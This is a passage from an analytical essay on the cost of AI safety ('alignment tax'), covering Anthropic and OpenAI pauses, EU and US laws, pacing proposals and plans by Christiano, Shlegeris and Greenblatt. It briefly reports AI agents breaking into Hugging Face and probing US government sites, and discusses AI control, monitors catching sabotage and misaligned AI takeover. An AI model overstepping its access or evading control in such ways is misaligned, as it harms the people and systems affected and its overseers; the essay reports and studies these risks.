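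Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this reasoning, because in it a company that pauses alone against an equal rival achieves nothing. But at most one company can be ahead at a time. If three developers are nearly level, each may decide that it isn't the leader, and then none has to delay. The condition suits a company with a long lead, which can most easily wait, but it does little in a close race.

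Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change more mildly, as replacing an all-or-nothing trigger with more flexible responses. Either way, rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can withdraw before it becomes burdensome.

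### Faster progress and a later release

The new version of the policy got its first serious test in November 2026. It includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, which applies whether Anthropic has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what current models had done.

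Five days earlier, METR had published the estimate behind its finding of faster progress at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

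Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. The current version relies mainly on outside reviewers, a published plan for improving safety, and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain the dangers and its protections. Any duty to delay comes from the appendix and depends on whether Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead and the risk is significant.

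On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the decision in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

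If progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimates, a six-week stop in development forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week stop did before. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, which reduces sales without necessarily slowing research. A company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. The delay may therefore protect the public from hacking without addressing the acceleration that Anthropic reported three weeks earlier.

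### What share goes to safety?

No leading developer is known to publish a regular, audited figure for the share of its staff, money or computation that it devotes to safety. The available numbers measure different things, so they can't be added together. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring is current, but it covers only one safeguard and part of the company's computing. Its 20% for the Superalignment team was a promise based on the company's computing power in 2023.

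Staff numbers are no better as evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed the three kinds of competitiveness and later worked at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's count from more than two years ago, and staff in other teams may have done similar work.

The answer also depends on what counts as safety. A laboratory with 200 researchers might have 10 studying alignment, 40 training models to follow instructions honestly, and 30 working on security. It could truthfully say that 5% of its researchers work on safety, or that 40% do. The higher figure includes much work that a company would do anyway to make its product useful, and that work is not part of the tax.

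*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) called on large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Companies keep much of their work private, so publications are a poor guide to their budgets, and the public can't tell how far any developer is from the target.

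### Do developers slow down when they need to?

Several people who left AI companies in 2026 think the companies don't do enough on safety. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

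These former employees knew how the companies made decisions, but their statements don't show how much the companies spent. The companies can point to real delays, though they alone decided when each delay had lasted long enough. The table lists the main cases.

| What the developer accepted | How long or how much | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept the first Claude for research | About a year, to March 2023 | A forecast |
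| OpenAI tested GPT-4 before release | About six months, to March 2023 | Its own judgement |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in summer 2026, longer for the largest run | An incident, followed by a rule |
| OpenAI slowed its work on Astra | Five weeks at most before release | A rule |
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | Up to 11 days in September and October 2026 | An incident |
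| OpenAI expanded its monitoring | About 20% of the monitored computation, with no end date | An incident and a rule |
| Anthropic postponed its latest model | Six weeks or more from 30 November 2026 | A judgement that safeguards needed more time |

Developers accepted their longest delays before the market for chatbots was large. Since then, they have accepted delays of weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about a seventh of the six months that Yudkowsky's rule would add to a one-year project. In Gan's model, the best common rule adds 51 months. No developer is known to have accepted a delay close to six months or 51 months since 2023, though neither figure measures how much delay safety needs.

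Incidents prompted the broadest stops in training. Part of the cost of those stops therefore came from having done too little earlier, since stronger isolation in June might have prevented both the attack on Hugging Face and the pause that followed. The rule for Critical models, by contrast, made OpenAI slow down over an ability that Astra might have, before anyone had misused it. But the rule let OpenAI continue as soon as the company itself judged the safeguards sufficient.

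Developers, then, sometimes accept a delay of a few weeks despite competition. The former employees' criticism applies more strongly to longer delays, because the companies have avoided promising them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and that OpenAI's November essay argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. It is still unknown whether OpenAI or Anthropic would hold back a model for six months while a rival sold a better one.

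## Can laws and international agreements make every developer pay?

Laws and agreements could in principle make every developer pay the alignment tax. The laws on advanced AI passed by December 2026 mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents. The European Union can go further and order a company to fix or withdraw a dangerous model. No treaty limits the development of advanced AI, although the heads of several American AI companies now support slowing it down together.

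### How a common rule works

A rule that applies to every developer removes the competitive advantage of skipping safety work. Suppose a law requires all companies to run eight weeks of checks on their programming assistants. The company in the earlier examples still postpones $160 million of sales, but its rivals have to wait too, so it keeps its lead and its customers. The tax remains, because everyone gets the better software eight weeks later.

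The rule works only if it covers enough developers, inspectors can detect violations, and the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating. These conditions are easier to meet when the tax is small. If the rule required a filter like Anthropic's, a developer it didn't cover could undercut the others by only about 1%, and few customers would switch to an unfamiliar foreign supplier to save that much. Many more would switch if the rule instead let that supplier release a better model two months earlier.

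Small violations can be harder to see. Turning off a 1% filter barely changes a company's electricity bill, while skipping eight weeks of checks leads to a suspiciously early release. But the earlier audit calculation showed that inspectors do not need to catch most small violations.

### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models, summarise their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category.

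The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

For a large company, 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. The table shows how often the Commission would have to catch cheats for the maximum fine to deter them. It assumes that a company spends half its revenue on computation and loses a week's sales for each week of delay.

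| What the company skips | Gain, as a share of annual sales | Detection rate at which a 3% fine deters skipping |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that adds 1% to computation | 0.5% | 17% |
| One week of checks | 1.9% | 64% |
| Monitoring that adds 20% to computation | 10% | None is high enough |
| Eight weeks of checks | 15% | None is high enough |

The fine is therefore large enough to enforce a small tax but not a large one. Removing a model from the market is a stronger threat. If a fifth of a company's sales were in Europe, six months of exclusion would cost it 10% of its annual sales, as much as it would gain by skipping the 20% monitoring for a year. But European customers would also lose the model, so the Commission may hesitate to remove it.

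Detecting violations is a weak point of EU enforcement. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, complained Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act (quoted in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its AI Office also sent developers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

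The duty to reduce serious risks could impose an alignment tax, because a developer might have to delay a model or add expensive monitoring to comply. The size of the tax depends on which measures the Commission accepts as enough. If it accepts those companies already take, the Act will mainly stop them from doing less.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, describe the risks of each new frontier model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, about eight hours of sales for a company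 that sells $20 million a week.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have forced a company to hold back a finished product, but the final law left it out.

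These are mostly duties to disclose. They can still affect behaviour, since a company may be embarrassed to publish a weak plan, and SB 53 makes a company's published promises enforceable. But a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less, and it can change its framework if it publishes the reasons. Reliable figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. If a company with $10 billion in revenue assigned 40 people to this work at $500,000 each, it would spend 0.2% of its revenue.

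The American threshold may also miss important models. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold will cover a shrinking share of dangerous systems. A company that has trained one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer under SB 53, but it doesn't have to publish the same risk information about its smaller models.

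### Bills in the US Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It also uses the 10^26 threshold, but would let officials adjust it. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, and that the largest would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews.

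A federal law could also weaken the rules states have already made. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A single national rule covers more developers than separate state rules, but if Congress makes it too weak, no state can impose a stricter one.

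In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too would require outside evaluations, but the evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicting that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026), but a strict evaluator could still lose the next year's contract.

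The draft would also make it hard for the government to block a model. Officials could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Officials would have to prove this to a federal court, which would weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Hashim notes that critics objected because the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

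Under such a rule, uncertainty about a model's aims would rarely be enough to delay it. METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, but that is very different from proving that disaster is imminent. Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

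A month later, in the second part of his essay, Dario Amodei proposed something stronger, a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. He also wrote that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken companies' liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The speed limit would be a real burden on companies, because it would restrict what they build as well as what they disclose.

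Senate negotiators have considered a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would also override state laws. A duty of care could enforce quite a large tax, because a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have run the eight weeks of checks. But courts usually decide that after someone has been harmed.

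The table separates what each law or proposal would make developers disclose from what could cost them performance or time.

| Law or proposal | Main duties to disclose | What could cost performance or time | Penalty or power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Documentation, incident reports | Reducing serious risks | Fines up to 3% of turnover, removal from the market |
| SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, model risks, incidents | Following the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
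| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Safety framework, incidents | Audits, following the framework | Commerce Department rules and audit licences |
| Anthropic's draft | Results of outside evaluations | A court order against a model | Court order for imminent, very large harm |
| Senate draft | Not the main purpose | Duty of care | Power to block unsafe models |

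Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

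### Using real taxes and subsidies

Governments could also change the price of safety. Eyal and Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, argue that companies keep the rewards of powerful AI while the public bears much of the harm. The two legal scholars propose four measures:

- Tax credits for basic and applied research on AI safety
- Credits for customers who buy safe AI products
- Tax penalties that rise if a company keeps breaking safety rules
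- Public safety research, paid for with the money from those penalties

The measures suit different parts of the alignment tax. A 50% research credit would cut the programming company's $5 million bill for safety training to $2.5 million, but it wouldn't shorten the eight weeks. If a buyer values a safe assistant 5% less because it completes fewer tasks, a 5% customer credit would make up the difference. Public research could lower the cost of safety for everyone, but if the penalties worked well, companies would pay few of them and the research fund would shrink.

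Compensating companies for delay would be much more expensive. At $20 million a week, the government would have to pay $160 million for one company's eight-week wait, and more if the company lost customers permanently. Requiring all the companies to wait would be cheaper.

Like the subsidies AE Studio proposed, these credits could end up paying for ordinary product development. They would be harder to abuse if they were tied to an independent audit, like the discounts Jensen favoured.

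### Proposals to slow the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents could cause far more damage than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its promises.
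2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two depend on other companies and governments. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

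When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the AI race, Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). But Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A limit on speed can protect the leading company as well as the public. A government or an independent body would be better placed to set the limit, though it would still depend on the companies for much of its information.

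Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more specific rule in November. Laboratories would adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text, so a lower loss means a stronger model. For example, the laboratories might agree not to go below a certain loss until their monitors caught 99% of attempted sabotage in tests. All of them would then face the same kind of delay.

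In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is useful for forecasting how capable a model will be, but that a limit based on it would need other rules to correct its drawbacks. In particular, loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could stay within the limit and still use that stage to make its models more capable.

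Other measures could fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computation. The last figure could show whether a company that had promised to slow down was still using most of its computation to build stronger models.

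Outsiders would have to trust whoever checked these figures. When METR assessed the speed of progress at Anthropic, the company could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and say whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Rival companies might accept this arrangement if they trusted METR, but rival governments would probably want to send their own inspectors, and the company would then risk revealing its methods to a foreign state.

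An agreement that included China could build on existing rules, proposals and contacts, though none of these commits China or the United States to slow down. China has regulated generative AI services since 2023 and has required labels on AI-generated content since 2025, but these rules deal mostly with content and not with whether AI systems have the right aims. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China called for international cooperation, including on safety. Chinese and Western scientists have gone further at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a 2024 statement from Beijing, they proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. China and the United States have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

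### The case against racing

Some people argue that a country should skip costly safety work because its rival will skip it too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply that racing isn't in a country's own interest, even if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near and very powerful. They represent the choice with a table of invented payoffs, where only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. The first number in each cell is a country's payoff according to people who favor racing, and the second is its payoff after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections.

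| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Country races | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

They lower the value of both countries racing because that makes several disasters more likely, including loss of control over AI and a war to stop a rival from getting ahead. They also lower the value of racing alone because the winner might not dominate for long. AI companies can't yet reliably stop a well-equipped state from stealing their models, and a country about to fall behind might sabotage its rival's data centres.

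But even in the corrected table, racing has the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a higher payoff if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that will race whatever happens. They argue that no country faces such a rival, because a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back, and can influence it further with agreements or threats.

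Their corrections mainly reduce the penalty that an agreement would need. For holding back to be the better choice whatever the rival does, the penalty for racing has to exceed 2 with the racers' numbers, but only 1 with the corrected numbers. The figures are invented, but it is reasonable to conclude that enforcement can be weaker when a country expects to gain less by winning.

Another argument for racing is that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, so a slowdown would delay their work too. Amodei accepted a version of this argument against the slowdowns proposed in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He thinks extra time would be useful now because today's models offer plenty to study. Supporters of racing also point out that delay postpones medical and economic benefits, and that an authoritarian state might win the race. Amodei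 shares both concerns, which is partly why he wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China while seeking an agreement with it.

Threats might work where agreements fail. Under one proposal, states would sabotage any project that came close to building superintelligence, so nobody would gain by trying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence but could also lead to nuclear escalation. They doubt it could last long, since better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers make progress without large data centres, which are easy to attack.

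### Models that anyone can download

Even a rule that covered every leading company would leave out people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. A government can fine the developer or stop companies from hosting the model, but it can't recall copies already downloaded, so it has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

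The months of delay let regulated companies bear some alignment tax and stay competitive. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found, a developer six months behind pays about 3.6 times as much as the leader for the same performance. The leader could then bear a tax of up to 260% and still match that developer on cost. With a three-month lead, the limit would be about 90%. In practice the limit is lower, because companies that host open-weight models don't have to recover training costs and can charge less.

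Slowing down shrinks this lead. If open-weight developers keep their pace, a leader six months ahead that slows by a quarter will stay in front for two years, but one that stops will do so for only six months. The followers might slow down too, since some of them learn from the leaders' published research and model outputs. A short or moderate slowdown is therefore possible without China, but the six months that Yudkowsky's rule would add to a one-year project might use up the whole lead.

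Models behind the frontier can also be dangerous. If models can cause a catastrophe once they reach a certain level of capability, an open-weight model will reach that level some months after the frontier does. A rule for the leading companies can give people those months to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws, but it can't permanently stop the dangerous capability from spreading.

### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

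The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a hopeful example of an agreement that made everyone pay. It phased out CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Substitutes turned out to be affordable, so joining cost little. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

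This fits Christiano's argument that a small tax makes coordination easier, but the comparison with AI has limits. It is easy to check whether a refrigerator with a substitute chemical keeps food cold, but nobody can yet reliably check whether an AI system has the right aims. Cheating on CFCs is also easier to detect because the gases can be measured in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI developer's training methods leave no such trace. The temptation to cheat may also be greater with AI, since a country might hope for a lasting military advantage rather than slightly cheaper products.

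The comparison is stronger on innovation. Some of the substitutes weren't ready for sale when governments signed the treaty, and the coming ban gave chemical companies a reason to develop them. A law requiring every AI developer to monitor its models would likewise create a market for cheaper monitoring, so making developers pay the tax could also help reduce it.

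## When does it make sense to reduce the tax, and when to pay it?

Reducing the tax makes most sense when it is too large for society to pay but research could make it small enough. Paying it makes most sense when the research is likely to fail or needs more time. Most proposals combine the two, but they differ on how likely the research is to succeed and how much developers and governments would give up.

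### Where research helps most

In his 2015 essay on technical and social approaches, Christiano wrote that society could probably handle a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI, but not a tenfold one. He therefore valued raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of full efficiency more than raising them from 1% to 10%, or from 0.001% to 1%.

Suppose society has a 1% chance of coping if safe systems are 1% efficient, a 10% chance if they are 10% efficient, and a 70% chance if they are 90% efficient. Raising efficiency tenfold, from 1% to 10%, adds only nine percentage points to the chance of coping, while raising it ninefold, from 10% to 90%, adds 60.

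Christiano made an exception for people who expect one project to leap far beyond human ability within days or weeks, because a project with a long lead could then accept a tenfold loss of efficiency. But at 0.001% efficiency, a leap that takes an unsafe system one week would take a safe one almost 2,000 years. Anyone who expects such a leap should therefore care most about raising efficiency from 0.001% to 10%, and may not need to raise it further.

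*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) argues for selective safeguards, which gives another reason to work on very inefficient systems. Suppose a company uses its safest method for only 0.1% of its computation. If that method is 0.1% efficient, it doubles the company's total cost, so the whole system is 50% efficient. If researchers make the method 1% efficient, the whole system becomes 91% efficient. Christiano ranked this kind of improvement low, but here it would reduce the overall gap to a size he thought society could handle.

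Gooen suggests reserving some sensitive decisions in AI development for expensive, carefully vetted agents, perhaps with government approval. He accepts that this wouldn't work if the danger were spread over too many tasks to isolate, but he doesn't expect it to be.

### A model of the two responses

A small invented model shows how the value of research depends on coordination. Research makes the tax small with probability q, and otherwise the tax stays large. Society copes with a small tax with probability s and with a large one with probability l. Then:

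chance of success = q × s + (1 − q) × l

If q is 0.5, s is 0.7 and l is 0.1, the chance of success is 0.35 + 0.05, or 40%. Raising q by one percentage point adds s − l points, here 0.6, to the chance of success. Raising s by one point adds q points, and raising l by one point adds 1 − q points, both 0.5 here.

Better coordination can make research more or less valuable. If regulators learn to enforce small taxes more reliably and s rises from 0.7 to 0.9, each point of q adds 0.8 points instead of 0.6, which makes research and coordination complements. But if s stays at 0.7 and governments learn to enforce a large tax, raising l from 0.1 to 0.5, each point of q adds only 0.2. Research and coordination are then substitutes, because society has a fair chance even if the research fails. A real treaty would probably raise both s and l, and research would gain value only if s rose more than l.

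| Situation | q | s | l | Chance of success | Gain per point of q | Gain per point of s | Gain per point of l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Research will probably fail | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 13% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Research will probably succeed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 64% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Governments can enforce a large tax | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 70% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

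Pessimism about research matters because each point of q may cost much more. A point is still worth 0.6 in each of the first three rows. If $10 million would raise q by 0.1 points or l by 0.2, then under the second row's assumptions a donor would gain 0.06 points by funding research and 0.19 by funding preparation for a large tax.

The model treats the three probabilities as independent, but Christiano expected an incompetent society to fail at both research and coordination. Suppose society is equally likely to be competent, with q at 0.8, s at 0.9 and l at 0.2, or incompetent, with q at 0.2, s at 0.5 and l at 0. The averages match the starting case, and the overall chance of success is 43%, almost the same as before. But if the research fails, society is probably incompetent, and its chance of coping with the large tax is 4% instead of 10%. Waiting to see whether research fails before preparing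 for a large tax is therefore riskier than it appears in the simple model.

### Who decides what the safety budget buys?

A developer can give up a lot for safety and get little in return. Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In a 2026 essay for Redwood on efficient trade-offs, he examines a common model in which a developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can then either improve safety techniques, so that each sacrifice provides more protection, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more.

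The model works well for what Shlegeris calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the concerns of the people asking for safety but is too pressed for time to wait. It may have a rival a year behind and think it would be disastrous if the rival caught up. It will choose the measures that give the most protection for the time they take, so better techniques lead directly to more safety. Persuading it to accept more delay could do harm, because it has already weighed the danger from its own system against the danger from its rival's.

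Shlegeris points out that making this developer more capable also tends to increase its safety budget. If further progress becomes less valuable to the developer as its lead grows, it will spend more of its resources on safety. He expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances reach other companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking.

He calls the other case "limited political will". Here the developer cares less about the danger, but people who care more have some influence over the developer. If valuable employees threaten to quit, for example, the company may agree to changes up to a certain cost and let the employees choose them. The employees will pick the changes they think give the most protection for that cost, so the model still applies. If the company shares their values but doubts the danger, good evidence of it can also increase the budget.

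The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous. Suppose a company will accept four weeks of delay. It could spend two weeks testing for hidden aims, which would cut the risk of disaster by three points, and two weeks monitoring its internal agents, which would cut it by two. Or it could spend all four weeks on a filter for offensive jokes, which wouldn't affect the risk. Employees who understood the danger would ask for the tests and the monitoring, but a company trying to calm a public outcry over a joke would build the filter. Research that halved the time needed for the tests would then make no difference, and if the company accepted eight weeks of delay, it might only build a better filter.

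Outside assessors and governments can distort the choice in similar ways. Assessors have to focus on dangers they can explain to their audience, so companies will focus on those too. Lawmakers have to name the required measures in advance and choose ones that inspectors can check, and companies will lobby to change the law.

A legal limit on the total risk of an AI takeover would avoid this, because a company could meet it in the cheapest way. Shlegeris thinks such a limit is implausible. He expects companies to impose a takeover risk of something like 10–20% a year, and he thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If companies did pass a legal risk test, he would suspect the assessments were wrong.

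People who try to influence a company through outsiders should therefore consider which measures they can win. The burden on the company matters, but so does whether the public can understand a measure, who supports it, and whether anyone can check that the company has carried it out. Techniques that work even when a company applies them half-heartedly also become more valuable. This is one reason Shlegeris favours AI control, which means safeguards designed to hold even if the AI system tries to defeat them. Outsiders can test these more easily than a system's aims. Shlegeris has also become less interested in having a few employees install easy safeguards, and more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

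### Plans for different amounts of time

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will there is and how much lead time it can provide. In outline, they are:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States, China and other governments | An agreement that slows AI for years |
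| B | The US government | A longer lead for American developers |
| C | The leading company | A pause of some months, using up the company's own lead |
| D | A small group of employees at the leading company | Cheap safeguards |

Employees under Plan D have almost no safety budget, so they depend on research that has already produced safeguards needing few resources. Under Plan A, developers could use methods that need a lot of resources while researchers worked on better ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a version of Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people must avoid AI's risks to benefit from the growth.

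Plan C combines the two responses most closely. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft by Greenblatt and a co-author on what a responsible company should do with a lead of one to 12 months. By default, the company keeps improving its AI systems until they can take over AI research and safety research. It then stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to check and improve their alignment. Once it trusts them enough, it hands them the job of developing their successors.

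A later pause produces more safety research per month because the AI systems doing the research are more capable. If AI triples the speed of research at an early stage and makes it ten times as fast at a later one, a four-month pause produces as much research as 12 ordinary months at the early stage and 40 at the later one. But to pause late, the company first has to keep more dangerous systems under control. If its controls might fail before then, it could pause earlier, but the draft suggests that accepting some of this danger probably keeps the total risk lowest, because it leaves more time to prepare a safe handover. A company with a long enough lead can pause both early and late. Slowing down early may also barely reduce a company's lead if its security is so bad that its main rival advances mostly by stealing its work.

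The company shouldn't use up its whole lead, because safety measures may keep slowing it down after the pause. Suppose it has two months left and its alignment method makes all later progress take 25% longer. A rival that skips the method will catch up in ten months. If the method adds only 5%, the rival will need three and a half years.

If a method's tax is low enough, the company could also share it with its rivals, who could use it without falling behind. If the tax stays high, they will probably refuse to use it, and the company would then have to stay ahead of them, persuade governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. A pause is therefore much more useful if it produces a method with a low tax.

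Another option in the draft is for a company to stop improving its AI, let rivals overtake it, and spend all its resources on safety research for others to use. This would show governments and competitors that the company was serious about the danger. But the research would help directly only if the new leading company adopted the results, and according to the draft, a company's leaders are quite unlikely to agree to such a plan.

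According to the draft, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, even with a responsible company in the lead. The plan also requires leaders who would slow down for several months, but the longest delay OpenAI or Anthropic announced in 2026 was six weeks, with a possible extension.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that even a pause of several months would be far too short. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky has called any result short of an effective treaty to shut AI down "a sad little consolation prize" (The Decoder, *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*). MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe is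 the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

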